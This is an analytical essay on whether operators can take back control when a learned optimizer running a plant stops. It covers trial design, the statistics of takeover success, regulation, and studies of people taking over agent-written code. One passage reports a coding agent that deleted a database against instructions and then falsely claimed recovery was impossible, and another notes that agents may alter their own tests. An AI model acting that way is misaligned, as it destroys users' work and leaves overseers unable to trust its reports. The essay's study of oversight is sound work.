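Airline pilots must pass regular simulator checks to keep flying, and few control-room operators face anything as strict. Copying those checks may have limited benefit, though. The China Airlines captain had passed two in the year before the accident, and had practiced engine failures in 11 simulator sessions when he first trained on the 747. The NTSB thought that more manual flying would probably have helped the Asiana pilot notice the falling speed and add power, but the airline's policy was to use as much automation as possible.

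Plant operators have some advantages over pilots. They can put a column on total reflux while they think, whereas a plane has to keep flying, and they can often call an engineer. But they don't always have more time. The China Airlines captain had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between the first sign of trouble and taking over, and a column at 98 that is drifting by 0.4 a minute reaches its limit in five minutes.

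Accident reports are also a biased sample. Investigators don't write long reports about crews who restarted the same engine and flew on, so three accidents can show how a takeover fails but not how often takeovers fail.

The most important difference between these accidents and taking over a plant from an optimizer is that in all three accidents somebody knew the right response. The training manual for the 747 covered the rudder, Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and Asiana's pilots needed only to add power earlier. Engineers had flown and tested these aircraft in nearly every condition that mattered. An optimizer may be holding a plant in a state that nobody has run by hand and for which nobody has checked the simulator. Clear modes and a good read-back would still show the operator that he now controls the steam valve, but not which way to move it.

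## Testing whether the takeover works

Someone at the plant, usually a plant manager or process safety engineer, has to approve a learned optimizer before it controls a unit. The vendor can show that person months of steady operation and large steam savings, but neither shows what will happen when the optimizer stops. To find out, the plant has to turn the optimizer off in the states where its operators will find the loss hardest to handle, and time what they do.

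### Choosing where to remove the optimizer

It is tempting to start each trial from a normal operating point, because the simulator loads it by default. A crew that passes there has shown only that it can still do the old job. Engineers should instead run the policy on the simulator through a year of recorded feeds and weather, and rank the states it reaches in four ways:

- time until the nearest limit if the optimizer stops
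- distance from anything in the records of manual operation
- valve travel left
- number of valves that have to move together to get back

The worst few from each ranking become the starting points, because a single ranking would miss some of them. For example, a column at 96 with its steam valve almost shut is a fair distance from its limit but has almost no way of staying at 96.

Some states need no trial because arithmetic is enough to determine whether the takeover would work. One example is the column at a setpoint of 96.8 with no conventional controller ready, if the fault starts at the top of a swing. The approver has to accept the risk of a failed takeover in that state or have the setpoint lowered to 94.8.

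A busy operator can't hold the exothermic reactor at 350 K either, so the trial there tests the backup cooling controller. Software can repeat the switch to the backup hundreds of times overnight, including the jacket's real lag, and the total delay has to stay well under the reactor's 9-second limit. Operators need to be tested only on what they do when the screen shows that the backup isn't ready.

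### Running the trials

Trial participants should be chosen at random from the roster of operators who will be on shift. Volunteers will probably be the keenest operators, and the engineers who trained the policy know too much about it to be representative. The trials should use the plant's real control screens and include the newest operator and someone covering two units at night.

Each session should look like an ordinary shift, with an hour or more of quiet and other work to do, and the optimizer should fail at a random time without advance notice. In some sessions it should stop with an alarm, in others it should stop just as a pump fails, and in others it should keep running on a bad sensor, which is the hardest failure to notice. The conventional controller should be ready in some sessions and out of service in others. The approver has to keep those two sets of results separate, because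 20 successes with a working controller are mostly evidence that the controller works.

The same operators should also take over from conventional control at the old average of 95. Without that baseline, the test can't show whether a poor result comes from the optimizer or from a unit that was always hard to run.

CISA recommends a similar order for any AI in a plant's control systems, with quick, rough tests first, then tests on realistic equipment that isn't running the plant, and only then the live plant.

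### What to record and what counts as a pass

The measures can come from the control system's log. Amazu and colleagues took theirs from the log of the formaldehyde simulator, and they also ranked each outcome from 1 (safe) to 5 (an imploded tank or an overheated reactor), with a shutdown at 4. This scale separates a clean recovery from a lucky one. Their grading of recovery times is a worse model for a plant because, in the tank scenarios, it compared participants with each other. The fastest quarter counted as optimal, and would have counted as optimal even if everyone had been too slow.

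Plant staff should set the pass marks before the test, based on the unit's own deadlines. The table gives pass marks for the column at 96.8, with a fault that raises the variable by 0.4 a minute and no conventional controller.

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time from the first sign to the first correct action | 6 minutes at most, which leaves the 2 minutes the column needs to respond |
| Time to a stable state | An average of 95 within an hour, then half an hour without leaving the range of 90 to 100 |
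| Limits crossed | None |
| Trips | None. Starting total reflux in good time is a pass |

Before the trials begin, engineers have to write down which moves count as correct in each state, or they will be tempted to credit whatever happened to work. The six minutes allowed include no spare time, so an approver who sees most operators acting in the sixth minute should ask for a lower setpoint, even if everyone passed.

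It is also worth recording whether the operator asked permission before stopping the optimizer, since phoning a supervisor first uses up part of the available time.

### What 20 takeovers can show

Suppose a plant runs 20 such takeovers and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)²⁰. The largest p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

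Twenty successful takeovers in 20 trials rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 14%. A crew that fails at one takeover in ten would succeed in all 20 trials about 12% of the time, and one that fails at one in twenty would do so 36% of the time.

| Takeovers without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

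The true failure rate may be far lower than the 14% bound, but the bound matters for the decision. Suppose the optimizer stops in a bad state four times a year and each failed takeover causes a trip that costs $2 million. At a 14% failure rate, those trips would cost about $1.1 million a year, nearly twice the $600,000 the optimizer earns at 96.8, so twenty clean trials aren't enough to show that the optimizer pays for itself.

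One failure in the 20 takeovers raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 22%. The plant would then need 13 more takeovers without a failure to bring it back to 14%. If the plant fixes the problem, it can restart the count from zero, but it must not drop the failed trial and keep the other 19.

The formula also assumes that the takeovers are independent. If four operators did five each, and failure depends mostly on who is at the panel, the test is closer to four trials than 20, and the bound is nearer 53%. Having 20 operators do one each is better, if the site has that many. The bound also applies only to the mix of states and faults in the trials, so it doesn't cover a state that nobody thought to include.

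Times carry more information than passes. Suppose the 20 takeovers have a median of five minutes and typically vary by a factor of 1.2 either way. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, the plant can be 95% confident that at least 95% of takeovers finish within

5 × 1.2^2.4 = 7.7 minutes

where 2.4 is the standard multiplier for 20 measurements. That is inside the eight-minute deadline, so the same trials now support a bound of 5% instead of 14%. The weak point is the assumed curve. An operator who settles on the wrong explanation may take 20 minutes, and a curve fitted to people who understood the fault says nothing about how often that happens. I would use the timings to decide where to add trials, and the plain count to decide whether to approve.

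### Switching the optimizer off on the live plant

A simulator trial can make a takeover look easier than it would be on the real unit, for example if the simulated steam valve never sticks. Planned switch-offs of the optimizer on the real unit catch some of what the simulator misses. They show whether the fallback controller starts from the right valve position, whether the alarms still suit the old operating point, and whether the written procedure matches the screens.

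Takeover drills cost little in lost production. If running at 98 instead of 95 is worth $1 million a year, or about $114 an hour, an eight-hour shift at 95 costs roughly $900, and twelve a year cost about $11,000. The larger cost is the risk of a trip, since a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $2 million trip adds an expected $2,000 to each drill, more than twice the lost production.

The first drills should therefore start with the variable at 95, in daytime and with notice, and hand over to the conventional controller. Later ones can include an hour on manual valves. An observer should put the conventional controller back in charge if the variable passes 99. With a rise of 0.4 a minute and a two-minute response, the variable would stop rising at 99.8. On a unit like the Yokkaichi tower, one shift without the optimizer requires about 32 rounds of manual valve adjustment and raises the steam bill.

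Live drills can't replace the simulator, because no sensible manager will remove the optimizer at the top of a swing in the middle of a feed change. Real failures will happen under such conditions, and staff should record the same four measures for each one as they do in the trials.

### The 35 days at Yokkaichi

An approver will probably hear about the ENEOS Materials trial, in which the optimizer ran for 35 days without a manual takeover. The trial is evidence only about how often people have to step in, and it is fairly weak. If the need for a takeover arises at random, 35 days without one rules out only rates above about 31 a year. The four years of routine service since then are much stronger evidence, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without a published count of interventions.

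The 35-day trial provides no evidence on whether a takeover would succeed, because no takeovers occurred. Plant staff told Yokogawa that they had no worries, because they could stop the AI and return to normal operation if things went wrong. They may well be right, but Yokogawa's account describes no test of this, and the operators who phoned during the trial were evidently less sure.

### Seventy-two hours without AI

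Under a proposal in AI safety circles, plants would have to prove that they can run for 72 hours without AI, within their safety and quality limits. The measures would be the time needed to reach safe manual control, error rates without the AI, and the share of staff who have taken part in a drill. Afterwards the AI would return in an advisory role before it regained its authority.

The support for the 72-hour proposal is an analogy with aviation and other automated work, plus an invented exercise. In the exercise, a team imagines losing the AI on a distillation column after three years. The team expects to stabilize the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but finds that it would take considerably longer and that a junior operator has never run the column with the optimizer off. The exercise is plausible but, as the proposal acknowledges, it isn't plant data. The proposal also doesn't show why the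 figure should be 72 hours rather than 24 or 200.

A long test catches problems that a short one misses. A 72-hour test spans nine eight-hour shifts, so most crews get a turn. It covers shift handovers, fatigue, laboratory samples and coordination with neighboring units. A cyberattack could easily keep an optimizer off for days. On the column, the test would cost about $8,200 in lost production.

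The 72-hour test can miss the dangerous part of a takeover, which comes at the start. The column at 98 can reach its limit in five minutes, but a plant can avoid that risk by lowering the variable to 95 before the 72 hours begin. The test also gives only one takeover as statistical evidence. It is a good second test for a crew that has already passed the short ones. The rule would also have to define "without AI", since running on MPC for three days is ordinary work, while running on manual valves for that long would be hazardous.

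### When earlier results no longer hold

Retraining can produce a policy with the same score that runs the plant in different states, so takeovers tested from the old policy's extreme states may be irrelevant to the new one. Widening the permitted range can do more damage. At a setpoint of 96.8, the crew with a median takeover time of five minutes has eight minutes to take over and is late less than 5% of the time. If engineers raise the setpoint to 98, the crew has only five minutes and is late half the time, with no change in skill. To run at 98, the crew would have to complete even its slow takeovers within five minutes.

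The approval should therefore name one policy version, one permitted range and one fallback controller, and lapse when any of them changes. Engineers can shorten the retest by first running the new policy on the simulator and ranking its states again. If none of these states is closer to a limit, less familiar or left with less valve travel than the states already tested, a handful of takeovers may be enough to confirm the old result. Otherwise, engineers need to repeat the full set.

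Plants will often replace their models. The Yokkaichi staff told Yokogawa that their model kept the level within about 5% of its target, and that they were building a new one because they wanted about 2%. They said they could go straight back to the current model if the new one didn't work. That is a sound fallback if the new model performs badly in service, but it doesn't help an operator in the first minutes after that model stops.

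### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific legal requirement. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on them too much, and override or disregard their output. Overseers must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

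The safe state in Article 14 refers to the AI system, so a button that cleanly stops the column's optimizer could arguably satisfy the article even if the variable drifts from 98 to 100 over the next five minutes. A regulator might well read the article more strictly, but it sets no takeover time or number of trials, whereas the UN rule for cars sets a takeover time of ten seconds.

Most learned optimizers probably fall outside it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Gas includes the refining and treatment of natural gas. Oil refining, hydrogen, chemical plants and the nuclear parts of power stations are not covered. The operator must also be a company that its government has designated as critical.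 If the plants described earlier were in Europe, the Fadhili gas plant would be in a covered sector, but the Kawasaki refinery and the Yokkaichi tower would not.

Even there, the draft excludes AI that only optimizes performance or cost. It includes systems that trigger a safe stop or supervise another system's safety function, so a learned monitor that shuts down the optimizer could be high-risk even when the optimizer is not. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, which gives companies another reason to keep a conventional controller ready.

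An optimizer is hard to classify if its purpose is profit but its failure would be dangerous, as with one holding the exothermic reactor at 350 K. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reads the Commission's guidance as covering systems whose malfunction would endanger people or property, whatever their purpose. However, the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, tie a safety function to the provider's intended purpose and exclude systems meant solely for performance optimization or automation. Calling such a reactor's controller an optimizer may therefore not settle whether it is high-risk.

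A plant outside the listed sectors can still come under the Act if it buys equipment that EU safety law regulates and that uses AI as a safety component. For machinery, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) instructs the Commission to add requirements for such AI to the Machinery Regulation.

None of these duties applies yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the July amendment moved the date for the listed sectors from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) says that a system already in use before December 2, 2027 stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Whether Article 14 ever applies to a policy already in use could therefore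 depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies covers more plants, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark for a takeover. It recommends a failsafe that returns every AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, and vendor contracts that let the operator disable AI features. It also warns that operators may lose manual skills, and advises caution where AI directly controls equipment, because a problem can escalate before operators notice.

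Guidelines written for Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry cover how to evaluate the reliability of AI in plant safety. According to Yokogawa's account, two of the people who set up the Yokkaichi project, one from each company, had served on the committee that drew them up. The guidelines deal mainly with the quality of the machine-learning component, so a plant that follows them still has to design its own test of the operators.

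## Human fallback when the AI is better than any person

An operator who takes over from a learned optimizer replaces a controller that did the job better. AI systems now outperform people at many other kinds of work, and companies usually keep somebody on hand in case the system fails. Experience with plants suggests an argument that this arrangement weakens as the AI improves:

1. The better system reaches states that people would not have chosen, because some of its advantage lies there.
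2. People lose the ability to judge those states or to carry on from them.
3. People keep the right to switch the system off, but using it costs so much that nobody does.

### Where plants support the argument

Better control often leads to ordinary states. The column at 98 is still within the range its operators used to run by hand. Many of the gains from learned optimizers probably come from such familiar, stable states. Strange states are more likely on a unit like the Kawasaki crude unit, where a policy moves 13 valves at once. They also turn up in chess, where a weak partner made worse mistakes when paired with the engine Leela than with an engine designed for that partner.

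Judging the state an AI has reached and continuing from it are separate abilities. An operator who can't explain the optimizer's valve moves can still see that the column is at 98 and the limit is 100, because engineers wrote the limits down and instruments measure the variables. Someone reviewing an AI's legal strategy has no comparable measurement and may not learn for months whether the strategy was any good.

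Continuing what the optimizer was doing is harder, but operators rarely have to. They only have to reach a state they know, such as an average of 95 or total reflux. So the argument against human fallback holds only where people perform worse than the AI and can't reach a familiar state. The exothermic reactor at 350 K has no such state within reach, but most columns do.

Operators can use the off switch on much weaker suspicion if a conventional controller takes over than if the plant trips. Suppose an operator suspects that the optimizer is following a bad sensor, a fault that would cost $10 million if nobody stopped the optimizer. If stopping it trips the plant, at a cost of $2 million, stopping is worthwhile only if the operator thinks the fault is at least 20% likely. If a conventional controller takes over instead, stopping costs about $2,900, including the small risk of a trip, and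 is worthwhile if the operator thinks the fault is at least 0.03% likely.

People are more reluctant to switch off a better AI. It is wrong less often, so a given suspicion about it is more likely to be mistaken, and the fallback performs worse by comparison. Even if operators are right to leave it running every time, they could end up with no practice at stopping it.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, review the idea of "meaningful human control", which came out of debates about autonomous weapons. They argue that, besides having authority over a system, people must understand how it reaches decisions and have effective ways to correct it. They would let AI decide alone in low-risk work, require supervision in medium-risk work, and restrict it to supporting human decisions in high-risk work. However, some dangerous machines can't be run with AI only supporting human decisions.

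### Machines that nobody can take over

In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine that holds very hot gas in place with magnetic fields. The learned policy read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnet coils 10,000 times a second. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its performance but makes it unstable. If it drifts slightly up or down, the drift grows until the plasma touches the wall.

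If the drift grows at a rate of 100 per second, the delay rule allows a total delay of at most a hundredth of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a light. No one could ever hold such a plasma by hand, so the learned controller did not erode that skill. Conventional automatic controllers did the job before it, and in Lausanne a conventional controller formed each plasma before passing it to the policy. Before the experiment, physicists choose the target shape, the conditions that will end the run, and whether to run it at all. If Liu and Xu's rule for high-risk work applies anywhere here, it applies to those choices.

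A small tokamak can stop by letting the plasma go out, and the team can then try again. In a machine the size of a power plant, losing the plasma suddenly could damage the wall. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, is therefore due to have a system that fires frozen pellets into a failing plasma to spread the heat. A computer has to trigger it in time, so stopping safely also depends on an automatic system that can fail.

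Other machines rely on a second controller. The X-29, an experimental American jet that first flew in 1984, was so unstable that no pilot could fly it without computers. It carried three digital flight computers, each with an analog backup. The backup cooling controller on the exothermic reactor serves the same purpose. A backup should be a different kind of controller from the main one, or one flaw could disable both.

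Fission reactors need cooling even after shutdown, because the fuel still gives off about 6% of its full-power heat just after the reaction ends. Older plants need pumps and electricity to carry that heat away. NuScale, an American company whose small reactor design the US regulator certified in 2023, says the core will cool itself indefinitely by natural circulation, without pumps, outside power or any action by the operators. In designs like this, operators have little more to do in an accident than shut the reactor down. Natural circulation doesn't depend on operators staying in practice, but engineers have shown that it works only for the starting conditions they analyzed, not for every possible one, so an optimizer running such a reactor would have to keep it within those conditions.

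These machines show that people can accept having no manual fallback when engineers know the safe state and can test how the machine reaches it. Much of the work now going to AI has no known safe state and no testable way to reach one. When the software stops, no physical process will put a hospital's schedule or a company's accounts into a safe state.

### Taking over software that agents wrote

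Programming offers the best evidence outside process control, because researchers can measure how well people understand code. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their own code without seeing all of it, and spent up to 20 minutes adding features with only the chatbot.

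The students who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They did slightly better at adding features, but worse once the researchers adjusted for the better code they had started with. The agent had left them with better code that they knew less about, and an optimizer might do the same to an operator taking over a plant.

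Reviewing the agent's work carefully may have helped a little. The seven students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. But these groups were small, and the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming. They also averaged less than the chatbot users.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, ran a test closer to a takeover. Each of 35 participants wrote one short program alone and another with a language model, and read the description of a third. The experimenters then planted faults in both programs and in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participants to find them.

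| Code | Faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the model | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Using the model saved participants about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute of checking, but they missed 20% of the faults in the model-assisted code, against 11.5% in their own. They still did clearly better than on code they had never seen, so supervising the work helped. In interviews, 18 of 33 people rated their understanding of the two programs the same, so many may not notice that they understand the model-assisted one less well.

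Both experiments tested people on small programs soon after finishing them. A real takeover can involve code that agents wrote weeks earlier. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a programmer who went from producing a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. Reading one week of that output at 400 lines an hour would take 25 to 50 hours.

Some software teams no longer try to keep a human fallback. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described giving bugs to an AI to diagnose and fix because people could not follow the code. The team then runs regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. The fallback is a machine, and the tests do the job that limits and trips do in a plant. However, coding agents may change their own tests, a weakness that a plant's trip system is designed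 to avoid.

People still often take over agents' code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that human developers made 83% of the later changes to files that AI agents had created. Most changes to those files concerned features, and corrections were less common than in files that people had created. The count is good evidence that human upkeep is still normal, but it doesn't measure how long each change took or how well anybody understood the file. The most useful comparison would give developers the same follow-up task on human and agent code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) makes that comparison with agents instead of developers, because a human study would have needed too many participants.

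Taking over software is also easier than taking over a column. Code doesn't drift towards a limit while somebody reads it, and a team can usually restore yesterday's version, much as operators revert to conventional control. Restoring old code doesn't help if the agent has destroyed the data. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a working database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible, so anyone taking over at that point had to work out the state of the system from a false account.

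### A model of when to take back control

Yan and colleagues set out to calculate when a supervisor should step in. In their model, a project is always in one of two modes. Either the AI works alone, or a person directs the work with the AI's help and decides how much effort to spend checking. The AI makes two kinds of error. It can believe something false about the project, or try to do something it cannot do. Each error makes more errors of both kinds likely for a while:

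error rate = μ + (1 − e)·Σ (effect of each past error, fading with time)

Here μ is the rate at which errors arise without an earlier error causing them, and e is the checking effort, from 0 to 1. Checking reduces the number of further errors each error causes, but not μ. If each error directly causes 0.8 more on average without checking, one error leads to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 in total, counting itself. With e at 0.5, each causes 0.4 more and the total falls to about 1.7.

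Yan and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning policy to act as the supervisor in a simulation. The supervisor earns points for progress and final quality, and loses them for labor, checking, handoffs and erratic results. The policy takes into account when past errors happened, and switches more urgently to human control after a cluster of them. After a quiet period, it hands work back to the AI.

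| Strategy | Score, starting with the AI | Score, starting with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Learned switching | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching without memory of when errors happened | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| No switching | −98.1 | −96.0 |

Higher scores are better, and the units have no meaning outside the simulation. Switching scored higher than both fixed arrangements, but switching without the memory scored lower than leaving a person in charge throughout.

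How often people should be in control depended heavily on the assumptions, so a company whose estimates were slightly off could get a very different answer. In runs that began with the AI, the person was in control 46% of the time in the standard case, but 0.9% when errors spread half as strongly and 74% when they spread one and a half times as strongly. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 25% below its standard value to 25% above cut the person's share from 76% to 14%.

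Records of real agents support the idea that errors cluster. Yan and colleagues made better predictions for 78 held-out coding sessions when they included past errors, although those sessions contained only 52 errors. The records are not evidence for the model's assumption that checking stops errors from spreading.

It also assumes that the supervisor sees errors promptly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that with a delay, errors could build up before anyone responds, which may make steady supervision more valuable. The supervisor chooses how urgently to switch, but the switch happens at a random moment, so it is not an emergency stop. If the average wait were two minutes, it would still exceed five minutes about 8% of the time, and five minutes can be all the time available to correct the column.

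For a plant, the model's biggest omission is takeover time. It applies a fixed penalty to each handoff, then assumes the person works at full effectiveness. It leaves out the minutes a person may need to work out what the AI has done, and the skill they may lose after years of watching. Including either would increase the penalty just when errors have piled up, and might favor shorter spells of AI control or more checking throughout. The model is a useful argument for treating a run of small errors as a trigger for handoff, but a poor source of numbers.

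### Practiced people or tested machines

Keeping people able to resume control, and having them prove it in drills such as the 72-hour test, is useful beyond emergencies because people who can still do the work are better at telling whether the machine is doing it well. Herrmann describes a plant operator who, with a spare pump ready, deliberately ignores an AI's warning that a pump is about to fail, to find out how far to trust the warnings. An operator has to know pumps to run that experiment safely.

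Engineers who prefer a machine fallback can answer that practice doesn't help if the task is beyond anyone, and that machines are far easier to test. Twenty clean takeovers by operators rule out only failure rates above 14%, while 3,000 clean switches to a backup controller in a simulator rule out rates above 0.1%. This argument is strong for the first seconds or minutes after a failure, but weaker over the following days, when the problem is more likely to be one that nobody simulated. It is also weaker when the fallback for an AI model is another model with similar training, which may make the same mistakes, than when it is a PID loop, which fails for different reasons.

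### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Some people in the AI industry expect the question to disappear because humanity will leave the important decisions to AI. That view became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026. In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) described a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety are at stake, though he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge.

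Mills contrasted these remarks with those of rival executives, who had not named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

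Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will" and saying AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). Axios stood by its story. Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task. He called handing over governance "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month.

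Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying that they repeat slogans about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, agreed with him about the slogans. But the Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that his reply did not address his earlier remarks, and *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) rejected his disavowal.

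Expecting a handover is different from wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, urged a Harvard audience to reject what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will sideline humans. He said it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" (Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). The writer Scott Alexander defends a version of handover. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an essay critical of the idea, quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that its goals were fully aligned with theirs, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, knows of only one alternative to a handover that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent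 AI.

A plant optimizer falls on the task side of Amodei's line, where he sees a good case for more automation. But people can still lose the ability to take over a task without anyone deciding to give up control. This happens unit by unit, as operators retire and nobody practices. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears the same thing on a larger scale, a world in which "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

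Supporters of handing over dangerous tasks point to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once they are statistically safer. That reasoning holds for plants if the safety statistics include failed takeovers, but an average can hide failures that happen together. If 100 plants each trip once a year for unrelated reasons, their customers barely notice. If all 100 run the same policy and one flaw trips them on the same day each year, the average is the same but the region runs short of fuel.

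Handing over a column is also reversible, because the trip system is separate from the optimizer and the company can go back to its old controller. An AI that governed a society might control the people and equipment needed to switch it off. People would then have to satisfy themselves about the AI's goals before the handover, as Alexander requires, and they would have no second attempt if their test had missed something.
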